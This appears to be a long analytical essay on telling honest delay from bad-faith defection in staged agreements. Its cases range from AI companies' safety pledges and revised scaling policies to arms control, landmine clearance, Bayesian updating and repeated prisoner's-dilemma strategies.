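About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn it had never received close to 20 per cent. They said OpenAI budgeted far less for it each quarter and senior executives routinely refused its requests for extra capacity. Most thought the problem had worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever took part in the failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. One said it had existed from the beginning. These sources were anonymous, and some feared losing their jobs or shares, but Leike had made a similar complaint under his own name. OpenAI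 did not respond to Kahn's questions.

In the summer of 2024 a group of US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge and, if not, what share it was giving to safety research (Senator Schatz's office, *Letter to OpenAI*). OpenAI answered that it was still keeping the pledge, and that the pledge had always covered safety work across the company rather than one team.

The original 2023 announcement partly supports this answer, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But it pledged the compute to "superintelligence alignment", a much narrower subject than AI safety. With the broader definition, OpenAI could count work it would have done anyway, such as preventing misuse of its current products. The announcement described that kind of work as separate from the new team's.

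Tech Brew reported that a 2026 New Yorker investigation put the team's share at about 1 to 2 per cent, on the company's oldest hardware. This does not prove that OpenAI missed a deadline, because the four years do not end until July 2027. The refused requests and the end of the team are much better evidence that the company had changed its priorities, and they could have alerted an observer three years before the pledge was due. OpenAI could still show otherwise by publishing how much compute it owed and how much it has used.

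### Anthropic changes its promise before it falls due

Some promises take effect when something happens rather than on a fixed date. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised that if a model reached a dangerous capability, the company would have matching safeguards in place or pause. The third version of the policy, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, argued that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher, who reports both explanations, considers the change an example of companies weakening safety rules that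 conflict with releasing a model. She also cites the analysts Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

Kaplan's reason resembles reciprocal suspension, since Anthropic was withdrawing its restraint because others were not showing any. But its competitors had made their promises to governments and the public, so they had not broken a bargain with Anthropic. METR also found in its December 2025 comparison that seven other companies had written policies with conditions for halting development, although some were much weaker than Anthropic's.

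Karnofsky's account partly supports both sides. If the old rule encouraged staff to underestimate their models, replacing it could make Anthropic's assessments more honest. But the rule would have had that effect only if a pause had become a realistic possibility, so the company removed the promise just as it was beginning to matter. Downs and his colleagues would probably see this as a deep commitment that failed without enforcement.

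Anthropic probably did not break the Seoul commitments either. It gave public reasons, as the text required of a company changing its approach. But companies also promised in the same text not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stayed above the thresholds, and a strict reader could argue that a company may change how it keeps this promise but may not drop it. No court or committee exists to choose between these readings. In a treaty between states, the other party could have treated an announcement like Anthropic's as a repudiation.

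If a company revises a promise before its deadline, observers have no missed date to record. The best evidence is then a comparison of the old and new texts, together with what the company knew about its next models when it made the change. Outsiders can compare the texts but can rarely find out what the company knew. Agreements between states to limit AI capabilities would raise the same difficulty.

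Companies can also dispute whether the triggering event has occurred. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said this should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing goals of its own. OpenAI called its wording ambiguous and said those safeguards applied only if the model could also work autonomously for long periods. According to Gallagher, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure that ability.

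Google promised new evaluations whenever an update materially increased performance. An updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told The Midas Project that the older model's evaluations still applied, then said it had conducted additional ones.

### When California made frameworks compulsory

California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. xAI issued a new framework that referred to the law on 31 December 2025. When the company was late nine months earlier, it had at most broken a promise, but a developer that ignores the law can be fined up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher points out that this is a small sum for companies worth hundreds of billions.

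The law's penalties make companies more likely to keep their promises, but they also give companies a reason to promise less, since companies write the promises themselves. Just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate document for legal compliance. According to Gallagher, this document defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. If so, Anthropic could weaken the detailed policy two months later without breaking the law.

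### How often companies keep voluntary commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most systematic study of the question. It examines eight voluntary commitments that 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple made in July 2024. These included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting them from theft and reporting their limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

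The average score was 54 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, took the top six places. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. They averaged 17 per cent there, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores probably underestimate performance, because a zero meant only that the researchers had found no public evidence. The companies had promised to publish information for just one of the eight commitments, and they had good security reasons not to describe how they protected their models. Some of the 11 companies with a zero also did little model development of their own.

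The scores could also exaggerate what the promises achieved. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that public information does not show whether companies changed their behaviour because of the commitments or would have acted the same way anyway. The researchers also counted only companies' own disclosures and excluded press reports, so refusing a safety team's requests for compute would not have lowered OpenAI's high score.

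The study did not measure performance against deadlines, so it does not show how many companies were late. Apple had five months between signing and the end of the study, while the first seven signatories had 17 months. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies making such commitments in future publish a report six months later, listing what they had done about each one.

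## What a delay says about intent

Across the six cases, the length of a delay poorly predicts how it will end. This table compares eleven steps from those cases.

| Late party and step due | Length of delay | Stated cause | Who gained from it | Access for inspectors | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States: fuel oil for North Korea, October 1997 | Three months | Lack of money, poor ports | Nobody; the supplier ran up debt | Not needed; North Korea received the oil | Delivered in full |
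| United States and partners: first North Korean reactor, 2003 | At least four years expected | Finance, contracts, a bare site | North Korea put off full inspections | Frozen plants only | Never finished |
| North Korea: Yongbyon shutdown, April 2007 | Three months | Undelivered bank funds | North Korea, slightly | Restored with the shutdown | Done |
| United States: chemical weapons, April 2012 | Eleven years | Safety, permits, new technology | Nobody; costs rose | Inspectors watched destruction | Finished |
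| Russia: chemical weapons, April 2012 | Over five years | Lack of money | Nobody clearly | Inspectors watched destruction | Finished what it had declared |
| Syria: chemical removal, February 2014 | Four and a half months | Fighting on the roads | Syria, while others needed its help | Declared sites | Declared chemicals removed, others hidden |
| United States: plutonium fuel plant, 2016 | Never opened | Cost | United States, by cancelling | Disposal never began | Russia left the agreement |
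| Iran and six powers: final deal, July 2014 | Almost a year | Talks needed more time | Both sides | Daily at enrichment plants | Deal reached |
| Iran and United States: final deal, August 2026 | Still missing in December | Each blamed the other's breaches | Neither clearly | None at bombed sites | Lapsed |
| China: rare-earth licences, no date | Nobody can measure it | American breaches, according to China | China, if it wanted leverage | None; customs data only | Truce extended to January 2027 |
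| xAI: safety framework, February 2025 | Six months | None known | xAI, which released a model meanwhile | None | Published, then disputed |

The United States was eleven years late in destroying weapons it did not want, while Syria was less than five months late and was hiding part of its programme. But most of the steps in the table are there because people argued about them, so the table cannot show how often honest parties run late. Measuring that would require a larger set of promises, including ones that nobody disputed.

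### How often parties run late

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty (Ottawa Convention) gives each member ten years to clear the anti-personnel mines on its territory. A member that needs longer can ask the others for up to ten more years, and can then ask again. The treaty's *Article 5* page lists 63 members that have reported mined areas. Two of them, Palestine and Sri Lanka, have until 2028. About two-thirds of the rest (40 of 61) received at least one extension. Germany finished more than two years after its listed deadline and Hungary more than four years after its own, both without an extension.

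The rate was high from the start. Of the 26 members on the same list with a first deadline in 2009, 15 had already asked for more time by the members' meeting in 2008 (United Nations, 2008). Extensions have also tended to lead to more extensions. Only 11 of the 40 members have since finished, including Croatia, which did so in March 2026 according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), an annual report by campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions, judged that only four of the 32 members still clearing were on target for their current deadlines.

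Most of these governments probably want the mines gone, since the mines kill their own people, but some could have moved faster. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines complained in its *Statement on Mine Clearance* (2025) that the extension, intended as an exception, "has become the rule". It blamed war and falling aid for some of the delay, and a lack of political will and a permissive extension process for much of the rest. The two-thirds rate therefore covers all members, and the rate among those making a serious effort may be somewhat lower.

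The same treaty gave members four years to destroy the mines in their stockpiles, and long delays in doing so are much rarer. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) reports that 94 states have finished, while Greece has been overdue since 2008 and Ukraine since 2010. A government can count the mines in a warehouse, but it often doesn't know how many are in the ground or where they are. An observer should therefore compare a late party with others that had a similar task, even under a different treaty.

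For steps that require construction, the best-known figures come from the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg's database of more than 16,000 large projects. His co-author Dan Gardner says in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023) that a little under half finished on budget and about 8.5 per cent finished both on budget and on time. This implies that more than four-fifths of the projects that kept to their budgets still finished late. Outsiders can't freely check the database, and it includes Olympic Games as well as dams. But it suggests that a late reactor in North Korea or a late fuel plant in South Carolina was close to what anyone should have expected. The companies that missed the Seoul deadline only had to write a document, so these figures don't excuse them.

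Disarmament by armed groups can also run very late and still succeed. The Belfast Agreement of 1998, which largely ended the conflict in Northern Ireland, set May 2000 as the target for paramilitary groups to give up their weapons. The Irish Republican Army (IRA) agreed on a method with the international commission in charge only in August 2001. The commission then watched it put a first quantity of arms beyond use, according to The Irish Times' *Commission report in full*. In September 2005, more than five years after the target date, *Joint Statement* (Ahern and Blair, 2005) announced the commission's assessment that the IRA had given up all its arms. Lippert scores the agreement as a full success.

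In 2001 an observer would have found the IRA hard to classify. It had kept most of its weapons even though its political ally, Sinn Féin, had taken seats in the new government. This came close to taking the benefits of an agreement while withholding its own part. But the IRA later disarmed. A party's intentions can change, so a judgement that is correct one year may be wrong the next.

### From a base rate to a judgement

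Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an observer's mind. In its odds form it is:

odds of defection after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the party is defecting than if it is performing in good faith. The percentages below are invented to show how the rule works.

Suppose that 20 out of 100 parties are defecting, and that 80 per cent of defectors and 60 per cent of faithful parties run late. Then 16 defectors and 48 faithful parties will miss the date. Defectors make up 16 of the 64 late parties, so learning that a party is late raises the chance that it is defecting only from 20 to 25 per cent. The formula gives the same answer, since the initial odds of 1 to 4, multiplied by 80/60, become 1 to 3.

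If only 10 per cent of faithful parties run late, eight of them will miss the date along with the 16 defectors, and the chance that a late party is a defector rises to 67 per cent. The defectors behave the same way in both examples, but the chance is higher here because fewer faithful parties are late.

Suppose a late party from the first example also refuses to admit inspectors, as 70 per cent of defectors and 10 per cent of faithful parties would. The table includes this result and two that are more reassuring.

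| Chance of defection before | Evidence | Probability if defecting | Probability if faithful | Likelihood ratio | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Late, on a task where lateness is common | 80% | 60% | 1.33 | 25% |
| 20% | Late, on a task where lateness is rare | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| 20% | On time, on a task where lateness is common | 20% | 40% | 0.5 | 11% |
| 25% | Refuses access | 70% | 10% | 7 | 70% |
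| 25% | Grants access | 30% | 90% | 0.33 | 10% |

People who start from different estimates can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. If a late party refuses access, someone who began at 50 per cent should move to 90, and someone who began at 5 per cent should move to 33. With the rule, they can at least tell whether they disagree about the new evidence or about the party's earlier record.

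Famous cases of cheating are not enough to set the starting estimate. Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018), in *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, studied four proven violators: Germany after the First World War, the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea. They concluded that authoritarian governments and governments forced to accept an agreement are more prone to violations. Both claims are plausible, but a likelihood ratio compares how often violators have a feature with how often faithful parties have it, and a study of violators can supply only the first figure. The researchers acknowledge that their sample might look skewed, and reply that arms control agreements nobody violated are rare.

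### When two pieces of evidence are really one

Observers can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the party's intention is known. Suppose a party misses four dates in a row, each with the ratio of 1.33 from the first example. Multiplying them would raise the chance of defection from 20 to 44 per cent. But a single broken heating unit, like Libya's, could cause all four misses, and the later ones would then add almost no evidence to the first.

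A war can both delay a party's work and make inspections dangerous. If half of faithful parties at war would turn inspectors away, a refusal raises the chance of defection from 25 per cent to only 32 per cent, compared with 70 per cent in peacetime. An observer who used the peacetime figure would be treating the effects of war as evidence of bad faith.

News reports can create the same problem. The reports of a 75 per cent fall in rare-earth shipments all relied on one calculation, so together they were no better evidence than any one of them.

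### What the late party says

An early warning mainly shows that a party is not hiding the delay. A party that means to perform has good reason to give one, because it may need help or an extension. In 2006 the United States told the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention that it would probably miss its 2012 deadline by a wide margin, and it eventually finished. But Iran also gave notice in 2019, and its notice was of a decision to break the limits. Albania gave almost no notice and still finished soon after its deadline.

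An explanation that stays the same is somewhat better evidence of intent. North Korea blamed the undelivered bank funds throughout the spring of 2007, and it shut Yongbyon soon after they arrived. Russia's objection to the American plutonium plan, by contrast, grew from a request for a new protocol into a demand for an end to sanctions.

But some dishonest explanations are also stable, such as the Soviet Union's claim that its Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space. An honest party may have to change its explanation because it runs into new problems, as the American chemical weapons programme did with permits, an accident, a ban on transport and the threat of terrorism. A better test is whether an explanation makes a prediction that others can check. North Korea, for example, had said what it would do once the bank transfer went through.

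Observers can often test a new date by comparing the pace it requires with the pace so far. Croatia released 51.72 square kilometres of suspected mined land in 2024 and had 59.44 left at the start of 2025, 14 months before its deadline. At the 2024 pace it would release about 60 square kilometres in those 14 months, and it did finish in March 2026. Bosnia and Herzegovina planned to release almost five times as much land in 2025 and 2026 as it had in 2024, and ICBL-CMC judged that it would still miss its 2027 deadline.

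Even a reasonable forecast can fail for honest reasons. Cambodia released 328 square kilometres of land in 2023, close to its target of 345. In 2024 it released only 100 of a planned 168 and discovered previously unknown mined areas. Observers have much less reason to believe a new date from a party with no funded plan and no record of progress.

### What it has paid for and delivered

Spending on destruction is usually a sign that a government intends to meet its obligations, because one that plans to keep its weapons has little reason to pay for destroying them. The United States spent tens of billions of dollars destroying its chemical weapons. But it also spent eleven years building a plant to dispose of its plutonium and then cancelled it. A government can intend to comply when it starts paying and change its mind as the cost rises.

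A lack of spending can mislead too. Common Dreams' *States must keep their word landmine survivors and mine affected communities* (2008) quotes a campaigner who accused Britain and Venezuela of having no plans to remove any mines before their 2009 deadlines. Britain, which was responsible for minefields in the sparsely populated Falkland Islands, did not finish until 2020, but that was more than three years before its extended deadline. Venezuela also finished before its extended deadline.

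Partial delivery is reassuring if the party gives up something it cannot easily recover. The first weapons the IRA put beyond use in 2001 turned out to be the start of full disarmament. But Koch and colleagues found that Weimar Germany, Iraq and North Korea all offered partial compliance after others had discovered their violations. A cheater can give up part of a programme to protect the rest, so observers also need to ask whether the party made the offer before or after it was caught.

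Outsiders also need to know how much a party held to begin with. The Independent reported that nobody knew exactly how many weapons the IRA had possessed, although the commission and two clergymen who witnessed the disposal believed all of them were gone. In its own account, in The Irish Times' *IICD report*, the commission relied on an IRA representative's word that nothing was left. The following January, according to the conflict archive CAIN, the commission had to report on allegations that the IRA had kept some weapons.

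Even accurate progress figures can mean several things. In 2024 Ethiopia released about 600 square kilometres of land suspected of being mined, but it searched or cleared less than half a square kilometre of that. It removed the rest from its database after assessments found no mines there. This work was useful, but it is weak evidence of how quickly Ethiopia can clear mined land.

A delay is more worrying if the party delivers everything except the valuable items. China bought soybeans and aircraft roughly as promised but was slow to deliver yttrium, which American industry badly needed. The landmine campaigners also complain of long delays in clearing borders and military zones, where a government might still want its mines. But valuable items are often the hardest to deliver, even for a party that intends to comply. Chinese officials may have to check that yttrium will not end up in a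 military engine, and a border minefield may be within range of a hostile neighbour's guns. Cyprus says its remaining mines are in areas it does not control.

A late state is more clearly showing ordinary delay, rather than breach, if the unfinished part has no special value. Nobody has suggested, for example, that the last American chemical weapons to be destroyed were more useful than the rest.

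### Who gains, and what inspectors can see

A delay is less suspicious if the late party loses or gains little by it. Iran, for example, could do almost nothing with the extra 100 kilograms of heavy water it held in November 2016. But a party can gain from a delay and still perform, as Syria did when it finally sent out the chemicals it had declared. Governments sometimes violate agreements for very little benefit, as the Soviet Union did at Krasnoyarsk. Outsiders may also misjudge what a government values, especially if its officials want different things.

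Access is probably the best of these signs, because it lets inspectors check the other claims themselves, as they did when critics accused Iran of stalling in 2014.

A party can also let inspectors see only the places where it has nothing to hide. Inspectors monitored North Korea's frozen plants for eight years, including years when North Korea was seeking the means to enrich uranium elsewhere. Access to declared sites provides good evidence about those sites but weak evidence about the rest of the country.

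Refusing access can have an innocent explanation too. Foreign donors complained that Russia was secretive about its chemical weapons programme, but Russia destroyed its declared stockpile. Iran may fear that inspections of its bombed sites would help its enemies attack them again. Such explanations make a refusal less damning, but without access outsiders still cannot say where Iran's uranium is.

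### Three common errors

Observers often treat a rival government as if it were one person with one plan. In 1997 a North Korean official could have concluded that Washington was deliberately withholding oil, when the supplier was short of money. In China, provincial officials or nervous suppliers may similarly cause delays.

Observers can also make the opposite mistake. The Chinese researcher Zhou Mi, for example, attributed a coordinated American chip rule to differences between agencies. An observer should find out who made the decision and who could have reversed it.

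Governments also judge their own delays more generously than those of their rivals. The United States accused Syria of stalling while the destruction of America's own chemical weapons was behind schedule, and it treated small delays in oil deliveries to North Korea as acceptable. Officials know about the budget disputes and broken equipment behind their own delays, but they usually see only the missed date when a rival is late. One remedy is for them to ask whether they would have believed the same explanation for the same delay from the rival.

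The most serious error is to watch the timetable and miss a violation elsewhere. Libya's broken heater, for example, gave almost no evidence about the mustard agent Libya had hidden (the likelihood ratio was about 1), because hiding the agent did not make the heater more likely to fail.

An observer therefore needs to estimate the likelihood of each suspected breach separately. In April 2014, Syria was becoming more likely to finish shipping out its declared chemicals, but its forces were still using chlorine as a weapon.

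### How a defector can imitate friction

A government that has decided not to perform can usually create a real obstacle instead of inventing one. It can request too little money, leave jobs vacant or choose the slowest way to get a permit, then truthfully report a shortage of funds and staff. Bosnia and Herzegovina attributes its slow mine clearance to shortages of money, staff and equipment, and to inadequate laws. There is no particular reason to doubt its good faith, but a government that was stalling could give the same explanation.

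Defectors can also learn which signs observers look for. They can warn of delays early, hand over their least valuable items and invite inspectors to sites where there is nothing to find. In the earlier example, 30 per cent of defectors granted access, so admitting inspectors lowered the estimated chance that a party was defecting from 25 to 10 per cent. If 80 per cent of defectors learned to admit inspectors to harmless sites, doing so would lower the estimate only to 23 per cent.

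When extensions are easy to get and almost every member asks for one, a defector's request attracts no attention. The mine campaigners want members to grant extensions only for the period covered by a detailed plan with costs. Such a plan would commit a government to figures that others could check the following year, though it would not reveal the government's intentions.

The signs of good faith that are hardest to fake are actions that hurt a defector more than a faithful party. A promise is about equally easy for both to make, but giving inspectors access to undeclared sites is much more dangerous for a government with something hidden there. Destroying or converting valuable material, as Iran did with its most highly enriched uranium gas in 2014, is also a greater sacrifice for a defector.

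## How to respond while the cause is still uncertain

Even if the other side knows how likely it is that a late party is defecting, it must still decide how to respond. Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in his 1961 article "After Detection—What?". Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes his warning that even excellent inspections will not deter a country that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. Iklé thought that such a country would often be right, because international outrage fades quickly and the injured side may not want to risk its other policies over a violation it can no longer prevent.

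In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, an earlier study for the RAND Corporation, Iklé (1960) distinguished between measures that restore the military situation that would have existed without the agreement and measures that go further. He considered restoration alone a weak deterrent, because a cheat who is caught ends up no worse off than before. Suppose a secret violation is worth 10 to the cheat if it succeeds and nothing if inspectors find it. With a 90 per cent chance of discovery, cheating still brings an expected gain of 1, which a penalty of a little over 1.1 on discovery would cancel. With a 50 per cent chance, the penalty would have to exceed 10.

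Iklé wrote about violations that the injured side had already detected. When the other party misses a deadline, a government usually doesn't know whether a violation has occurred, and a penalty heavy enough to deter cheats may fall on a party that is late because its contractor went bankrupt.

### The threshold for acting

A government can make two mistakes here. If it acts against a party that was performing in good faith, it has raised a false alarm, at a cost of F. If it does nothing about a party that was defecting, it has missed a defection, at a cost of M. When the probability of defection is p, the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × F and the expected cost of waiting is p × M. Acting is better when waiting costs more, which happens when

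p > F / (F + M)

M includes only the loss that acting would have prevented. F and M therefore depend on which response the government chooses, so it can be justified in taking one step against a late party but not another. In a hypothetical example, a country supplies fuel in return for the dismantling of a weapons plant, and the dismantling is late.

| Response | F: cost if the late party is faithful | M: loss prevented if it is defecting | Threshold |
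|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 9% |
| Hold back the next fuel shipment | 4 | 10 | 29% |
| End the agreement | 60 | 20 | 75% |

If the chance of defection is 25 per cent, the supplier should ask for an explanation but send the fuel, because the expected loss is 2.5 from sending it and 3 from holding it back. If the late party then refuses to admit inspectors and the chance rises to 70 per cent, the supplier should hold back the fuel. It should still keep the agreement, because the expected loss is 14 from keeping it and 18 from ending it.

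The threshold can be very low when the next step is irreversible. If the supplier could never recover what it handed over, and a defector could use it to do damage worth 196, the supplier should withhold it whenever the probability of defection exceeds 4 / (4 + 196), or 2 per cent. That probability would be higher than 2 per cent for almost any late party and for many punctual ones. The agreement then needs smaller steps, because no realistic amount of evidence would make this step safe.

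The threshold can also be close to 100 per cent, even when the accusation is true, because M is close to zero if a response prevents almost no loss. For example, KEDO's decision to suspend fuel oil shipments to North Korea in 2002 did nothing to stop the enrichment that had provoked it.

The formula treats the probability of defection as fixed, but a rival can learn how the supplier responds. If it discovers that the supplier always sends fuel when the chance of defection is below 29 per cent, it can try to keep suspicion just below that threshold. Models of repeated games account for this kind of adjustment.

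### How one accident becomes a feud

The standard model is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, in each round, whether to cooperate or defect. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*, use the usual payoffs, which give each player 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player always does better in a single round by defecting, but two players who cooperate for many rounds do much better than two who don't.

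In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments, inviting people to submit computer programs to play this game against each other. Tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move, won both. According to *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), it won again when researchers reran the second tournament. They also found that the original set of entries was especially favourable to it, and that several lesser-known programs did well when random errors could change a move.

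Errors are a serious problem for tit for tat. The table shows what happens if player A means to cooperate in round 2 but accidentally fails, both when the two players use tit for tat and when they use a contrite version of it.

| Round | Tit for tat | Points, A–B | Contrite tit for tat | Points, A–B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both cooperate | 3–3 | Both cooperate | 3–3 |
| 2 | A fails by accident | 5–0 | A fails by accident | 5–0 |
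| 3 | B retaliates | 0–5 | B retaliates, A accepts it | 0–5 |
| 4 | A retaliates | 5–0 | Both cooperate | 3–3 |
| 5 | B retaliates | 0–5 | Both cooperate | 3–3 |

After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting until another accident interrupts them, and they average 2.5 points each instead of the 3 they would get by both cooperating. A second accident may restore cooperation or leave both players defecting. Over a very long game with rare random errors, they spend equal time in each of the four possible combinations of moves and average 2.25 points each.

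The 2008 slowdown followed the same pattern. North Korea and some of its oil suppliers each held back because of the other.

### Generosity and contrition

A generous tit-for-tat player sometimes forgives a defection instead of retaliating. If it forgives one defection in three, an accidental defection leads on average to two more before cooperation resumes, rather than to indefinite retaliation.

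Forgiving more often would end feuds sooner but would also invite exploitation. Suppose a player who otherwise always cooperates considers defecting once. Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the other player retaliates in the next round, the defector gets 0 instead of 3, and cooperation then resumes. When the other player forgives with probability g, the expected loss is 3 × (1 − g). Defecting brings no net gain if this loss is at least 2, so g can be no higher than one third. This limit also prevents a player from gaining by always defecting, which would require g to be above one half.

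This limit assumes that the game goes on forever. If the chance of another round is only 80 per cent, the possible retaliation counts for less and the safe limit falls to one sixth. At a two-thirds chance, an average of three rounds in total, the limit falls to zero. Below two-thirds, even certain retaliation does not make cooperation worthwhile. The general formula in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (Axelrod 2000) gives the same minimum chance for plain tit for tat with these payoffs.

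Contrite tit for tat relies on the player who made a mistake to accept punishment for it. Boerlijst and colleagues explain the strategy in terms of standing. A player loses good standing by defecting without provocation and regains it by cooperating. A player in good standing may punish one that is not, and the punished player does not retaliate, so one accident leads to only one punishment.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested these ideas by adding errors to the entries from Axelrod's second tournament. They also ran ecological simulations, in which strategies that score well become more common in the next generation. The generous version was highly effective against players that had not adapted to errors. Once the others had adapted, the contrite version did even better, because it restored cooperation quickly without leaving itself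 open to exploitation. A third strategy, Pavlov, which changes its move after a low payoff, did poorly.

But contrition works only if both players agree on who was at fault. Boerlijst and colleagues show that if one contrite player wrongly believes the other has lost its good standing, the two fall into the same feud as tit-for-tat players. In both the US-China truce and the 2026 memorandum between the United States and Iran, each government says the other broke the agreement first, so neither sees any reason to accept punishment. Generosity is more useful in such disputes because it doesn't require anyone to admit a mistake.

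### Penalties without blame

Economists have also studied how to punish when nobody can tell whether anyone cheated. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter modelled a cartel whose members can see the market price but not how much the others are selling. A low price may mean someone is secretly selling too much, or just that demand is weak. The members can keep the cartel together by starting a price war whenever the price falls below a set level and ending it after a fixed time.

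In the model, the threat of a price war deters all cheating, so every price war that occurs is a response to weak demand. The members know this, but they still have to carry out the punishment, because otherwise cheating would be profitable. For a staged agreement, this suggests a short suspension that starts automatically after a missed date, whoever is at fault, and ends on a fixed day. The main advantage is that nobody has to prove or confess anything, but honest parties will sometimes be punished for bad luck.

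George Downs and David Rocke argued for limited penalties in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995), which deals mainly with trade agreements. Governments face domestic pressures that they cannot predict when they sign, and other governments cannot measure those pressures accurately. Penalties severe enough to deter every violation could make governments unwilling to sign, or lead them to abandon the agreement in a crisis. Downs and Rocke therefore preferred penalties high enough to prevent routine violations but low enough that a government under exceptional pressure would break a rule, accept the penalty and stay in the agreement. This approach suits a late payment or shipment much better than a hidden weapon, which may do its damage before anyone can impose the penalty.

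### Where the models fit poorly

Most staged agreements have far fewer rounds than the models do. The 2007 North Korean deal had about two main phases, so neither side had much time to build a pattern of cooperation or benefit from forgiving a mistake.

The stakes in a staged agreement also change from step to step. Models based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma give every round the same value, so they don't cover a party that cooperates in the low-stakes rounds and defects in the high-stakes one. If the high-stakes step is irreversible, the other side may have nothing left to withhold.

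Retaliation in kind is not always possible either. Roberts points out that the United States would not answer a Russian violation of the ban on biological weapons by rebuilding the arsenal it gave up in 1969, because it no longer considers such weapons useful. It would have to respond in some other way, and the two sides would then have to agree on what counts as an equivalent response.

In the simple models, players also cannot ask why a move went wrong, let someone inspect the evidence or announce in advance what they will do next. Governments can do all of these things, so they have several responses milder than defection.

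### A ladder of responses

The responses below run from the cheapest and most reversible to the most drastic.

| Response | When it fits | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | Any missed date | A little time; it may reveal what the asking side knows | The question is too vague to answer, or the reply cannot be checked |
| Joint fact-finding | The parties dispute facts that a visit or shared data could settle | Access and some secrecy on both sides | The host shows only harmless sites, or the visitors disagree about what they saw |
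| Cure period | The late party can finish in a known time | The benefits of the step during that time | One period follows another without any penalty |
| Matched withholding | One side has a step of similar value that it can resume | Delay to its own side of the bargain | Each side matches the other's delay and both stop |
| Suspension | Defection is likely, or continuing would be dangerous | Most of the agreement's benefits, often including inspections | The conditions for resuming are vague or unrelated to the breach |
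| Termination | Defection is almost certain and the agreement no longer restrains the other side | All future benefits | The accusation was wrong, or the other side is more dangerous without limits |

A government does not have to try every response in order. If its own next step under the agreement is irreversible, it may have to withhold that step on the day it sends its first query about the delay. Under a binding treaty, it also has to respect the legal limits on countermeasures.

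A query is useful only if the other side knows what it has to explain. The United States first raised its concerns about a Russian cruise missile privately in 2013, but Podvig and Woolf report that it did not identify the missile by name until late 2017. Russia almost certainly knew which missile was meant, but the lack of detail gave it an easy answer, and the two sides never agreed on a set of facts. The United States publicly described the alleged violation only in November 2018, when it was about to begin leaving the treaty.

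The dispute over the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk went better. The United States raised it in the treaty's commission in 1983, and in 1987 three members of Congress visited the site. They largely agreed that the radar was unsuited to guiding missile defences, a finding that favoured the Soviet Union, but they doubted that it would be much use for tracking objects in space. Soviet representatives later conceded that point in the commission. The visit made the main Soviet excuse, that the radar was for space tracking, very hard to maintain, though it did not end the dispute.

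The length of a cure period should depend on the work that remains. Ninety days was enough for Syria to disclose where it had made its chemical weapons, but would have been pointless for the American destruction plant still under construction in 2012. The parties should also agree at the start what will count as a cure and what will happen without one. Otherwise, they will argue about both when the period ends.

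Matched withholding worked for North Korea in the 2007 bank dispute because North Korea set a specific condition that the other side could meet. Russia's conditions for resuming the plutonium agreement were neither specific nor possible for the other side to meet, since most had nothing to do with plutonium.

Terminating an agreement resembles Grim Trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other player first defects and then never cooperates again. In theory it gives the other player the strongest possible incentive to cooperate. It placed 7th of 14 in Axelrod's first tournament and 52nd of 62 in his second, where it did worst of the 39 programs that never defected first. Axelrod explains that it could not announce its threat in advance, so other players learned of the threat only after triggering it, and a single misunderstanding could also trigger it. A government can announce its threat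 but can still mistake a delay for a breach. Termination should therefore come last unless continuing is more dangerous than having no agreement at all.

### Does patience reward stalling?

Critics of arms control say that governments rarely get far up this ladder. In a foreword to Dodge (2026), *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Keith Payne, who co-founded the think tank that published it, argues that Washington values the negotiating process for its own sake. He says it is therefore "loath to call out and seriously act upon" violations, and keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. On this view, a government can stall as long as it likes because it knows the other side will always find a reason to wait.

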